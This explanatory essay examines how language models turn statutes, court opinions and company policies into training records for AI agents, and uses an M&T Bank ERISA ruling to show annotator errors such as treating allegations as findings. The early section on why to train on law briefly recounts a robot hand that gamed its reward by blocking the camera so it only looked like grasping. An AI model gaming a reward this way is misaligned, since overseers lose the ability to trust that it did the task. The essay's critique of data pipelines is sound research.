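# Errors introduced when language models turn legal and policy texts into training data

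## How legal and policy texts become training data

Statutes, court opinions, codes of conduct and company policies are normative texts, meaning that they set out how people should act or judge how they did act. Since the early 2020s, some researchers have proposed using them to teach AI agents how to behave. An agent here is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as placing orders or editing files as well as answering questions. Because long legal prose is poor training material, a language model first rewrites it as short structured records for the agent to train on. If a record omits an exception or gets a verdict backwards, the training data will contain that error.

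### Why train an agent on law

The idea starts from a difficulty in reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for each. In *Law Informs Code*, first circulated in 2022, Nay (2023) argued that no developer can specify the value of every action in every situation, so training rewards only approximate what people want. In one of his examples, engineers were training a robot hand to grasp a ball, but it earned the reward by hovering between the ball and the evaluator's camera, which looked like grasping. Even plain rules are hard to encode consistently. When 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued on the same driving data.

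Courts already produce many of the missing values. An opinion describes a situation, what someone did in it and how the court judged the act. Together these form the state-action-reward record that reinforcement learning needs. Nay built a system to convert opinions into such records, using cases on fiduciary duty (the obligation to put someone else's interests first). He expected that paying expert lawyers to label enough cases for training would be too expensive, so they would label a small set for checking and automated processing would produce the rest. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) presents court judgments as an alternative to the usual human feedback, which carries the biases of the people who give it.

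Another argument for using legal texts is their legitimacy. Developers could take values from surveys, paid raters or their own beliefs, but none of these has the standing of a legislature or a court. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who held power when it was made, and claims only that it is the most legitimate source available "if properly parsed". That condition is important because a training record that misstates a ruling does not carry the ruling's authority.

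Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give a more practical reason. Instructions to an agent are always incomplete, and the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has long addressed this problem. Suppose you tell an assistant to have a document delivered by 10 a.m. tomorrow for no more than $100. An assistant who picks a $95 courier over the $75 postal service has probably stayed within what you authorized. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may owe you the extra $50.

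By 2026 the field had a name, legal alignment, which Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) define in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Their definition includes work that uses the content of the law as a target and work that borrows lawyers' methods of interpretation or legal structures such as agency. Developers can put law into training data, a system's standing instructions or the filters on its output. Kolt and colleagues treat law as a lower bound on good conduct because it doesn't address many moral questions and strict compliance is sometimes unjust. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that general principles probably work best when particular cases give them content, which is another reason to want cases in usable form.

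### From document to record

In *Alignment Studio*, Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues (2024) considered training a model directly on IBM's business conduct guidelines, which contain 306 separate policies in 46 pages. They found that further training on the raw text might teach a model the vocabulary and general patterns, but gives too little signal for it to learn the policies themselves. Developers therefore use an extraction pipeline. They select and divide documents, use a language model (the annotator model) to fill in records, then filter those records and train on them.

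Selecting documents already involves judgment. For *Autodata*, a project at Meta, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) started with 7,800 court opinions and other public legal documents. An annotator model first screened each one for suitability. It was instructed to reject affirmances with no analysis, purely procedural orders and cases too tied to their own facts to yield a general principle, but to keep a document when in doubt.

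The next step is to divide each document into passages, which are easier to process than the whole. The system in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) processes a set of corporate lending principles one paragraph at a time, 90 in all. It discards any paragraph without a concrete requirement for the content of a loan application, including those that only define terms. This filtering is sensible, but it carries a risk because a definition in one paragraph can determine what a duty in another covers. The system does account for one such dependence by letting the model look up 16 policy exceptions in an annex when a paragraph refers to them.

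The annotator model then fills in a schema, the fixed set of fields and permitted values that every record must have. Take an invented sentence from a code of conduct: "Employees must not accept a gift worth more than $50 from a supplier unless their manager has approved it in writing." As a rule, it might become this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who is bound | Employees |
| Force | Must not |
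| Act | Accept a gift |
| Conditions | The gift comes from a supplier and is worth more than $50 |
| Exception | The employee's manager has approved it in writing |

To train an agent by reinforcement learning, a developer needs a situation in which the agent can act. The state might be that a supplier offers a purchasing clerk a $200 watch and her manager has not approved it. The action is that she keeps it, and the reward is negative. A court opinion describes the facts of its case, but a code of conduct has no such facts, so somebody must invent them. For a few of IBM's policies, Achintalwar and colleagues wrote scenarios by hand that complied with the policy, violated it or lacked the information needed to decide. They then prompted language models to produce many more for every policy. If the gift example does not mention whether the manager approved, it belongs in the third group. An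 annotator model that marks it as a violation has made an error, though a reader skimming the records would probably miss it.

Filters often judge records on something other than faithfulness to the source. The IBM team generated 100,000 synthetic examples of another kind, mostly questions and tasks about the guidelines. It kept about 76,000 for training after removing malformed ones and setting a small fraction aside for validation and testing. Kulikov and colleagues filtered much more strictly and ended with 2,800 accepted examples. In their pipeline, the annotator model extracts the issues, facts and holdings from an opinion, and a second model uses the extract to write a new legal question with a marking scheme. A third model accepts the question or sends it back, mainly based on how a weak and a strong model scored on it. Later rounds reuse the original extract, and no step compares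 it with the opinion again. If the annotator model misread the court's conclusion, a question built on the misreading could still score well as training material.

In the last step, the agent learns either by imitating good examples or by collecting rewards. Meta's pipeline teaches a model to answer legal questions, not to behave lawfully, but a project aimed at lawful behavior would need much the same earlier steps.

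Turning legal and policy texts into training data has become very cheap. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on US federal rulemaking, used a small OpenAI model to extract provisions from 17,198 proposed and 22,400 final rule documents for $67.60, including a repair pass. That is less than a fifth of a cent per document. Checking each document for five minutes would take a lawyer about 3,300 hours.

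### The parts of an opinion and of a rule

A court opinion mixes statements of very different status. Imagine that a nurse sues a hospital, claiming that it fired her for reporting unsafe staffing, and the hospital asks the court to dismiss the case at the outset. Both sides agree that she worked there and no longer does, but it is only her allegation that the hospital fired her because of the report. At this stage, an American court generally assumes that such allegations are true and decides whether they would give her a legal claim. The stage a case has reached, called its procedural posture, determines whether the court has found a fact or only assumed it.

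Suppose the court lets her case go ahead, because the statute protects nurses who report unsafe staffing to their employer. That is the holding, the part of the opinion that decides the case and can bind later courts. The judge adds that a nurse who went to the newspapers might fare differently. Nobody had asked the court to decide that, so it is a passing remark, which lawyers call dictum; it may persuade a later court but does not bind it. A second judge dissents, writing that the statute covers only reports to a regulator. Her view lost, however confidently she puts it. (Lawyers have their own long-running disputes about where a holding stops.)

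The opinion presents all of this in similar prose, often within a few pages, so a model could record that the hospital retaliated, which no court has found, or mistake the dissent's reading of the statute for the law. Kulikov and colleagues guard against some of these errors by instructing their annotator model to include the procedural posture along with the facts and to state holdings as specific conclusions with reasons rather than one-word verdicts.

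A rule imposes a duty on someone, usually with qualifiers: conditions, exceptions, limits of scope, and degree of force. The prompt in *DOCKET* separates obligations, permissions, prohibitions, conditions and exceptions, and arranges them in a hierarchy, with the general obligation at the top and its thresholds, exceptions and alternatives underneath. The hierarchy helps because an exception is meaningless without the duty it qualifies.

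Force is the qualifier that readers most easily overlook. "Must" ordinarily imposes a duty, "should" recommends, and "may" permits. An agent trained on records that turn every "should" into "must" would treat recommendations as duties, and the opposite error would lead it to treat duties as optional. One of IBM's policies plainly imposes a duty without using any of these words: "It is your responsibility to maintain IBM confidential and proprietary information".

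### What the accuracy figures mean

Suppose an expert and an annotator model each label the same 100 passages as describing a violation or not. The expert labels 20 passages as violations. The model labels 25, including 15 of the expert's 20.

Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real violations that the model found, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, here 0.67, and it is low if either of them is low. The plain rate of agreement is higher, at 85%, because it counts the 70 passages that the model and the expert agree contain no violation as well as the 15 violations they agree on.

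That 85% overstates how well the model does, because most passages contain no violation. A program that always answered "no violation" would agree with the expert on 80% of passages without finding a single violation. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement the two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. By chance, both would say "violation" in 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of cases and "no violation" in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, for a total of 65%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For the model, this is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57, compared with zero for the program that always answers "no violation".

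All of these figures assume the expert's labels are correct, but experts disagree. Suppose a second expert labelled the same 100 passages and matched the first on 85 of them. A model that copied the first expert perfectly would score 85% against the second. The model in the example, also at 85%, would agree with the first expert as often as the second does, and we could not tell from its score alone how many of its 15 disagreements were mistakes. Experts can reduce their disagreement by discussing their differences and agreeing on an answer, but some will remain where the text is ambiguous.

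Extracted rules are also hard to score because two competent people may divide the same sentence into different rules. According to *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), researchers usually compare a system's rules with those one annotator wrote, and count only exact matches as correct. The paper's main measure is instead whether the extracted rules match the meaning of the source sentence. This is close to extraction fidelity, the share of records that correctly state the source passage's content. It is more relevant to training data than exact matching, but it still depends on someone reading the sentence correctly.

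### Training, testing and restricting

Developers use such records to train an agent, to test one, or to restrict what one can do while it runs. In *Granite.Trust Policy Tools*, Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026) designed a single schema for all three uses. People wrote and revised the policies in their study. The researchers only suggest filling the schema automatically from documents, so they do not measure how accurately a model would do it.

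*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) converts regulatory texts such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, into test situations where an agent can finish its task more easily by breaking the rules. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) translates policy documents into machine-readable rules and warns that ambiguous language can make those rules incomplete or incorrect.

To restrict an agent at run time, a separate program checks each proposed action against the extracted rules. Mondl and Maisel (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, generate such rules from policy documents and agents' instructions. On a benchmark of medical tasks, their rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones, but this does not show how many of the rules are right. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists errors a model can make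 in translation: it may omit a clause, misrepresent a condition or add a rule that the source does not support. If a condition is missing from the extracted rules, the checking program cannot enforce it.

The same error has different consequences in each use. If the gift rule loses its exception for gifts a manager approves, a run-time checker blocks a clerk whose manager approved the watch, she complains, and an engineer corrects one line. A test with the same error marks a compliant agent as a violator until someone investigates the odd score. In training, the error may affect many examples, and the trained model has no single line that an engineer can correct.

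Much of the measured evidence comes from testing, run-time restriction, and legal research, where scholars use language models to label court decisions so they can count outcomes across thousands of cases. In all three, a model reads a normative passage and fills in fields, so the error rates are informative about the conversion step, but they are much weaker evidence about what an agent would learn from the errors.

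## One court ruling followed through a pipeline

Nay's *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* includes one complete record, which describes a lawsuit over the retirement plan of M&T Bank in Buffalo, New York. Trade journalists reported on a ruling that closely matches the record, so we can compare the annotator model's output with the judge's decision. The model labelled five actions by the bank as negative in the eyes of the court. In the matching ruling, the judge dismissed the claims against the bank and did not decide whether any of the five actions was wrong.

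### How Nay built the records

Nay started with the full text of more than 18,000 opinions, which Fastcase, a legal data company, exported for him. They came from US federal district courts and state courts between January 2018 and December 2022, and all mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty. He kept the 1,000 that discussed fiduciary duties most extensively. An opinion can discuss a duty at length without deciding whether anyone broke it, so this rule lets in rulings from early in a case, before anyone has tested the accusations.

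The annotator model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, released in November 2022. It had to rewrite each opinion as a series of steps in time order, each a state-action-reward record. All of the opinions were far too long for the model to process at once, so Nay's software fed them in piece by piece, carrying forward a short-term memory of who the parties were and what had happened. The software also had the model revise its results for concision and accuracy. The prompts also included instructions to leave out most text unrelated to the facts, such as discussion of other cases.

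Both choices are reasonable, but they are risky for rulings in unfinished cases. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit usually summarizes the complaint first and rules many pages later, so a model that processes the text in pieces gets the accusations long before the decision. Judges also often explain the standard that applies while discussing other cases, so a model that skips that discussion may miss the explanation that the facts are only assumed.

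Nay then gave the model its results and asked it to "reflect" on their quality. He dropped any opinion where the model wasn't confident that the results were relevant to describing real fiduciary obligations. Just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each. Like the filter in Meta's pipeline, this one could miss a misreading, because an accusation misreported as a verdict still reads like a substantive description of a fiduciary's obligations.

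To justify having a model write the labels, Nay cites a study by Perez and colleagues in which people agreed with 90–100% of the labels on test items that a language model had written. He expected his labels to be more reliable because they came from court opinions, which he counts among the most trustworthy labelled data. But in the Perez study the model made up the items, so a reader could judge each label by reading the item. A label extracted from an opinion is correct only if it matches what the court decided, and a reader needs the opinion to check that.

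### What the test measured

Nay used the records to test three OpenAI models. Each was given the state and the action and had to predict whether the reward was positive, negative or unsure. He scored only the steps labeled positive or negative. These were split roughly evenly, so a model that always answered "positive" would have scored about 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when its stated confidence was above 50 out of 100 |
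|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | Gave no confidence scores |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 81% |

Curie's score is less surprising given that picking at random would have scored about 33%. The models had three options, and one of them, "unsure", was never the right answer on the steps that counted.

Nay took the rising scores as a sign that models' understanding of legal standards would keep improving. However, text-davinci-003 had written the labels, so its 78% partly measures how often it agreed with itself. Suppose 10% of the labels were wrong. If the model repeated all of those mistakes in the test, 10 of its 78 percentage points came from matching wrong labels, and its true accuracy was 68%. If it gave the right answer every time the label was wrong, its true accuracy was 88%. A model that misread a situation once is likely to misread it the same way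 again, so I would expect its true accuracy to be nearer the lower figure. Its five-point lead over text-davinci-002 is also hard to interpret, because the older model had to match labels that another model had written.

The descriptions can also give away the answer. The model that wrote the states and actions worked from the court's opinion, and its wording was often loaded. In the last step of the M&T record, the state is that plaintiffs accuse the fiduciaries of failing to monitor the plan's investments, and the action is that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments". Someone who knows no fiduciary law could guess that the label is negative. A fairer question would describe what the bank did, such as how often it reviewed the funds, and leave the model answering it to work out whether that was enough.

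Nay guarded against memorization by using records that were not on the internet, so the models could not have learned the labels in advance (although news sites had reported the outcomes of at least some cases). This precaution doesn't help when the question itself contains the answer.

### The M&T Bank case

A 401(k) plan is an American workplace retirement plan in which employees invest part of their pay, usually by choosing from a menu of funds. A federal law, ERISA, imposes fiduciary duties on those who control such plans. M&T Bank reported in its plan's annual filing for 2019 that one current and four former members of the plan had sued in May 2016. They accused the bank, its parent company, the committee that ran the plan and various others of favouring funds that earned fees for the company.

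According to a summary by NAPA, an association of retirement plan advisers, the complaint alleged that in late 2010, eight of the plan's 23 investment options were M&T's own funds, with expenses about 90% higher on average than those of similar funds in similarly sized plans. M&T then bought another bank, Wilmington Trust, and the "Fiduciary Defendants" allegedly added six of Wilmington's funds to the plan despite their high expenses and poor or nonexistent track records.

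On 11 September 2018, Judge Frank Geraci granted part of the defendants' request to dismiss the case. PLANSPONSOR's *Judge Moves Forward Some Claims in M&T Bank Proprietary Funds Suit* quotes his order at length. The plaintiffs had argued that M&T Bank and its parent were fiduciaries because their shared board appointed and removed the committee's members. They relied on respondeat superior, the doctrine that makes an employer answerable for what its employees do at work. Geraci held that neither company was a fiduciary of the plan, and that two Wilmington subsidiaries that managed or advised on the funds were not fiduciaries either. Castro-Pagan (2018), in *M&T Bank Workers Advance Suit Over In-House 401(k) Investments*, reported that these four companies would not have to defend the lawsuit, but the committee and its members would.

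Nay does not cite the opinion behind his sample, so the match is based on wording, which is very close. In the record's second step, M&T Bank "expanded their proprietary funds offerings in 2011" by adding six "expensive, poor-performing" Wilmington funds. PLANSPONSOR attributes nearly the same sentence to the complaint, but with "the defendants" as the subject, which suits the word "their" better than a single bank does. The third step closely follows another of the complaint's accusations, and the first resembles a phrase that Geraci quoted about appointing and removing committee members. The journalist and the model probably both drew on the judge's summary of the complaint.

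The record might instead come from a later order in the same case that repeated this background, but that would do little to support the labels, because the case ended in a settlement. After Geraci's ruling, the two sides exchanged evidence and filed a settlement agreement in December 2019. According to PLANSPONSOR's *M&T Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million to Settle Self-Dealing Suit*, M&T Bank or its insurers would pay $20.85 million, and an independent consultant would review whether the plan should keep the bank's own funds. Bloomberg Law (2020) reported that a magistrate judge gave final approval on 3 September 2020, more than two years before Nay's paper appeared. A judge who approves a class settlement decides whether the deal is fair to the class, not whether the defendants broke the law.

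### The six steps compared with the ruling

The table compares each step of the record with how, according to PLANSPONSOR, Geraci handled the corresponding claim. Two of the claims need some background. Mutual funds often sell the same investments in several share classes with different fees, and the retail class usually costs more than the institutional class. Collective trusts are pooled funds for retirement plans and are often cheaper than mutual funds.

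| Step | Action in the record | Label | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M&T Bank appointed or removed members of the committee | Unsure | Held that this did not make the bank a fiduciary |
| 2 | M&T Bank added six expensive, poor-performing Wilmington funds | Negative | Let the claim go ahead against the committee, without deciding whether the funds were a bad choice |
| 3 | M&T Bank left employees in costlier funds that provided "identical" management | Negative | Left for later whether there were good reasons to use the costlier shares |
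| 4 | M&T Bank and its board failed to review trustees' performance at reasonable intervals | Negative | Called it "premature" to analyze exactly what the duty to monitor required |
| 5 | M&T Bank offered its own costlier funds instead of collective trusts | Negative | Let the claim go ahead and left the factual disputes "for another day" |
| 6 | M&T Bank failed to monitor the plan's investments | Negative | Made no such finding, and noted that the committee was responsible for selecting and removing investments |

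In all five negative labels, the model treated an allegation as a finding. In steps 4 to 6 it kept the words "Plaintiffs allege" in the state, but described the alleged conduct as fact in the action and attributed the condemnation to the court. In steps 2 and 3 it left out even those words. Step 3 is the clearest example, because Geraci expressly left open the point that the model recorded as settled. He wrote that evidence might show prudent reasons for offering the retail shares, or might show that the plaintiffs were wrong to call them identical to the institutional ones. The model put "identical" in quotation marks in the record without identifying whose word it was.

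The five labels also name the wrong party. The claims about the funds went ahead against the committee and its members, but the record attributes all of that conduct to the bank. Only step 4 is partly right, since M&T Bank reported that some claims against the directors survived. However, its state concerns monitoring the committee, while its action concerns "trustees", and according to M&T Bank's *Form 11-K* (2019), the plan's trustee was an outside company, T. Rowe Price Trust Company.

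Using "M&T Bank" as shorthand for all the defendants is understandable, since Leagle's *In re M&T Bank Corporation ERISA Litigation* lists 26 individuals besides the companies and the committee. Human writers do it too. Law360's *In re* page on the litigation has a summary from the day of the ruling in which M&T Bank Corp., the parent company, "must face" the trimmed lawsuit, although Castro-Pagan reported the same day that the parent was out of the case. The inaccuracy is small for a news reader but more serious in data about fiduciary duty, because whether you owe the duty depends on your role. A committee member who picks funds carelessly may breach it, while a company with no authority over the funds may not owe it.

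Finally, the record loses the procedural posture. Nothing in the six steps shows that the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss. This is a separate error from treating allegations as findings, because a reader who knew that every claim was an allegation could still think the court had weighed the evidence and sided with the plaintiffs. The claims had only survived the first challenge to them. Geraci repeatedly limited his conclusions to that stage, including his ruling that the claim about the bank's own funds was not too late under ERISA's three-year time limit.

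The record also leaves out most of what the judge did decide. It has no step for his holding that four companies were not fiduciaries, or for his dismissal of a claim that the companies had dealt with the plan's assets for their own benefit. Step 1 comes closest, since it describes the appointments on which the plaintiffs based their argument about the bank. "Unsure" is a defensible answer to whether the court approved of the appointments, which the court did not need to decide. But the record omits the court's ruling on whether the appointments made the bank a fiduciary. Nay also had the model summarize whether the court believed overall that a case involved a fiduciary duty. Comparing that summary with the steps, party by party, might have exposed the contradiction.

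### How the test favours this error

The model labelled step 1 "unsure", so it could use that label for this case. If it had also labelled the other five steps "unsure", none of the six would have counted in the test, because Nay scored only steps labelled positive or negative. With its actual labels, the record would supply five questions if it passed the relevance filter.

The same thing would happen wherever a court had not yet decided. Suppose 400 of 1,000 steps describe conduct that the court has not judged. The model correctly labels 200 of these "unsure", wrongly labels the other 200 "negative", and makes no other mistakes, so 20% of all labels are wrong. The test then drops the 200 "unsure" labels, which leaves 200 wrong labels out of 800, or 25%. These numbers are invented, and Nay does not report how many of his opinions were rulings on motions to dismiss, but dropping the "unsure"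 steps can only raise the share of labels with this error.

The scores can also penalize correct answers. A model that had learned ERISA well and was trained on accounts of the case would answer "unsure" to the five M&T questions and score zero, while one that responded to words such as "failed" and "costlier" would score five out of five.

### Whether the difference matters for training

Someone building a training set might not care whether M&T Bank really did any of this, because the agent can learn which conduct is acceptable about as well from a hypothetical as from a proven fact. A judge who assumes that the allegations are true and applies the law to them is doing something close to what the builder wants. Geraci's test for the claims about the funds also has a hypothetical form. It required the plaintiffs to allege facts that, if proved, would show that a proper investigation would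 have revealed an investment to be a poor choice.

I think this is a good argument for using such rulings but a poor one for these labels. For the share classes, the ruling supports at most a label like "probably negative, if the cheaper shares were otherwise the same and nobody had a good reason to avoid them". The defendants had argued that retail shares gave the plan more liquidity, and the judge declined to reject that reason without evidence. An agent that learned the plain "negative" would learn that a fiduciary should never choose the costlier class, which the court did not hold. For the duty to monitor, the ruling supports even less, because the judge would not yet define what the duty required.

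The defence fails completely for the bank itself. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, and the court in Geraci still held that M&T Bank was not a fiduciary. The fiduciary claim against the bank therefore fails even if you treat the whole case as a hypothetical.

### What the paper promised

Nay called his results "initial" and "provisional". He wrote that a team of paralegals was reviewing the data and would correct it where necessary. He then planned to generate a larger dataset, update the scores and release a "fiduciary duty understanding" dataset. The 27%, 73% and 78% figures describe labels from before that review was complete, so it would be unfair to judge the whole project by them.

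One record is also not enough to estimate an error rate. Nay printed this one to show the format, and authors don't usually pick a bad example for that, but the other records could be better or worse. The annotator model is also four years old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes of some kinds. The sample does show that a record can get the central facts of a ruling wrong without looking wrong. It describes a real plan and real funds, the misconduct is plausible, and the defendants later agreed to a settlement worth almost $21 million. A paralegal who read only the record would have little reason to question it. To find the errors, someone has to open the opinion and check who was still in the case and what the judge had been asked to decide.

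## What a fixed set of labels leaves out

A careful lawyer filling in Nay's fields would have avoided most of the mistakes in the M&T record, but she would still have struggled with the share classes, where the ruling supported at most a conditional "negative". None of Nay's three labels can express a condition. "Unsure" is the safest choice, but she would also have to use it for questions the court had not reached, so an agent would get the same label in both cases.

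A better annotator model misreads the text less often, but it still cannot record information that the schema has no place for. A loss comes from the schema rather than from misreading if even an expert with unlimited time could not record the information.

### Finding the holding

Meta's pipeline has a field for holdings, which is harder to fill in than a field for the date. Judges rarely identify their own holdings, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, even when they do, their exact wording does not bind later courts. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes the binding rule as an abstract concept, not an explicit piece of text. The annotator therefore has to construct the entry, and lawyers disagree about how to do it.

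On the traditional view, the holding is the rule the judge gave as the basis for the decision. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* lists four problems with this view: the opinion may state no rule, the rule may be too wide, it may be too narrow, or several appeal judges may state unrelated rules. In an extreme example from Lücke (1989), in *Ratio Decidendi*, an English court's whole judgment in 1864 was one sentence saying that the defendants should win. Lawyers have debated for generations what effect it has as a precedent.

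In 1930 the legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed finding a case's principle in the facts that the judge treated as material and the decision based on them. One of his examples was a woman who died of shock after seeing a car accident that threatened her child. Her husband recovered damages. If the judge treated the fact that she was the child's mother as material, the case covers mothers. If not, it also covers a bystander who dies of the same shock. A field for the injured person could hold "mother" or "witness", and both are true of her.

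Critics replied that the same facts can be described at different levels of generality, and that the facts don't determine which level to use. In a famous case from 1932, a woman claimed that she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could be liable to her without a contract. The product could be described as a drink, something people consume, an article for human use, or a thing that can injure if someone makes it carelessly. Each description gives a wider rule than the one before. A court's reasoning often favours one level, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it sometimes doesn't settle the matter. Sceptics such as Julius Stone concluded that a case has no single holding. Lücke disagrees, and defends a version of Goodhart's theory in which later judges compare the actual facts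 by analogy without first turning them into general classes. On that view, a schema should keep the facts in detail, and its users should distrust the one-sentence holding.

The same dispute affects the line between a holding and a passing remark, or dictum. Suppose the judge in the nurse's case had written that the statute protects "anyone who reports a danger to a person able to correct it". The nurse reported to her employer. The whole sentence may be the holding on the traditional view, but on Goodhart's view the part about other people goes beyond the facts and is only dictum. A field that offers "holding" or "dictum" makes the annotator choose between these views, and the finished record doesn't show that the classification was disputed.

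### Vague words and standards

Rules in statutes and codes have an official wording, but H.L.A. Hart argued that the wording can only settle some cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) retells his example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars. It is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial. An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but few people would want to keep it away from someone having a heart attack. Hart called this the open texture of language, meaning that a word has a core of settled cases and a fringe of unclear ones, where a judge must choose whether the rule applies with its purpose in mind.

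An annotator can correctly copy "vehicle" into the field for the forbidden act. The rule's uncertainty is lost later, when somebody writes scenarios from the rule and labels each one as compliant or not. Because no label means "the rule does not settle this", a model that labels the bicycle makes the choice Hart left to a judge, and its label looks as authoritative as the one for the car. Developers may not see many scenarios like the bicycle. Caputo suspects that models asked to illustrate a word will produce cases near its core, since those are the most likely outputs.

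Legal standards are vague on purpose. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which leaves most of the decision until someone knows the circumstances. An agent can learn almost nothing about what to do from a conditions field that contains only "reasonable care". An entry taken from a decided case is little better if it reads "failed to take reasonable care", because it records the verdict instead of the facts, much like "failed to monitor" in the M&T record. A useful entry would say that the driver was going 25 miles an hour in fog near a school. Even then, the agent cannot tell from one negative label whether the same driving would have been reasonable without the fog.

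### Principles and dissents

Ronald Dworkin thought that you cannot know what past decisions require without asking what they are for. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* summarizes his theory as a process in which a judge collects the interpretations that fit the existing decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. A dataset might contain two records labelled positive, one of a man uncovering his head to pray and one of a woman covering hers. The records look contradictory unless a third field, alongside the act and the label, gives the value that both people are serving, which is piety.

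Adding a field for the principle would help, but on Dworkin's account no annotator could fill it in from one opinion, because the right entry depends on the surrounding law and can change when a court decides another case. His view is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if the justification of a decision were binding, courts would also have to follow mere analogies, which they don't. A principle field is therefore best read as someone's interpretation. Dates and courts are much easier to record, and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) shows formally how information besides the facts can resolve conflicts between precedents.

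Dissents cause a more mechanical problem, because the majority and the minority disagree about the same conduct. If the pipeline makes a record from each opinion, the agent gets opposite rewards for the same action in the same situation. If it drops the dissent, a five-to-four decision looks unanimous. A separate field for the dissent fixes both problems, and it can hold the dissent's arguments as well as the vote. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Levels of Reasoning With Legal Cases* reconstructs the majority and dissenting arguments in one case and separates them into a factual level, a normative level and a level connecting the two. Judges who agree on what happened may still disagree about which legal category it belongs to, or about what ought to follow.

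### One close case, encoded three ways

Suppose a bookkeeper works for both a builder and a timber supplier. The builder tells her in confidence that it may run out of money within a month. A week later the supplier sends the builder $80,000 of timber on credit. She says nothing, the builder collapses, and the supplier sues her.

Three of five judges hold that her duty to keep the builder's secret outweighed her duty to protect the supplier, "though only just". They rely on two facts: she learned of the problem in confidence, and the supplier could have bought a credit report that would have revealed it. They mention that she had worked for the builder much longer than for the supplier, but they don't rely on it. They add that the answer might have been different if the supplier had asked her directly. The two dissenters would have found a breach, because she could have advised the supplier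 to check the builder's credit without revealing anything confidential.

| | Binary verdict | Graded score | Reasoned record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Silence: +1 | Silence: +0.2 | Silence was not a breach |
| How close it was | Lost | Kept, but without the cause | "Only just", by three votes to two |
| Grounds | Lost | Lost | Told in confidence; a credit report was available |
| On the other side | Lost | Lost | The supplier was also a client and stood to lose $80,000 |
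| Left open | Lost | Lost | The supplier asks her directly |
| Dissent | Lost | Affects the number | She could have suggested a credit check |

The binary record would be the same if all five judges had found the case easy. It also records "not a breach" as approval, and training on it gives an agent no incentive to find the credit check, which might have satisfied all five judges.

A graded score could replace the binary label. Here it would be the majority's margin divided by the number of judges, (3 − 2) / 5, or 0.2. But this measures disagreement among the judges, not how close they found the case. Five judges who all found the case very close but voted the same way would produce a score of 1. An annotator model could instead estimate closeness from the language of the opinion, but judges don't write on a scale from −1 to 1, and the number chosen can change what the agent does. Suppose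 a warning scores the opposite of silence, and the agent also earns 0.5 for pleasing the supplier, which only a warning would do. With the binary labels, silence scores 1 and a warning scores −0.5, so the agent stays silent. With the graded ones, silence scores 0.2 and a warning scores 0.3, so the agent gives the warning. The agent's choice depends on how 0.2 compares with 0.5, and nothing in the opinion supports that comparison.

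Two formal models of precedent from the philosopher John Horty differ in whether they include the judge's reasons. In his result model, a precedent consists of facts and an outcome. It controls a new case only if that case is at least as strong for the side that won, meaning that it has all the facts that favored that side and no new facts against it. The reason model, which *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out formally, also includes which of the favorable facts the judge considered sufficient for the outcome.

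Suppose another bookkeeper faces the same choice but has worked for both clients equally long. One supporting fact is missing, so her case is open under the result model. The reason model settles it, because both grounds for silence are present and no new fact counts against it. If the builder is too new to have a credit report, one of those grounds is missing and neither model settles the case. Neither model settles it if the supplier asks her directly, either, because that is a new fact against silence. The verdict alone includes none of these facts, so an agent could easily apply it to all three cases.

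Even the reasoned record inherits Goodhart's problem. "A credit report was available" might mean a credit report specifically, or any cheap way to check.

### Rules, cases or both

Researchers disagree about whether to start from general statements or decided cases when giving an AI system values. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model judges outputs against a written list of principles, and its judgments become training feedback. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that a model given roughly one principle, to do what is good for humanity, detected harmfulness better than a model trained on human feedback. More specific principles gave developers better control over particular behaviours. But the model's interpretation of "good for humanity" depends on its earlier training, and developers can't easily predict it.

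In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose starting from cases. They collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about the law, many of them from Reddit, and held workshops with 20 legal experts to learn which details affected which answer was suitable. For a mobile game company that sells user data, one such detail was whether children play the games. A language model then writes variants that change one detail at a time. Members of the public rate five kinds of response to each variant, from a refusal to a specific answer, on scales from 1 to 5.

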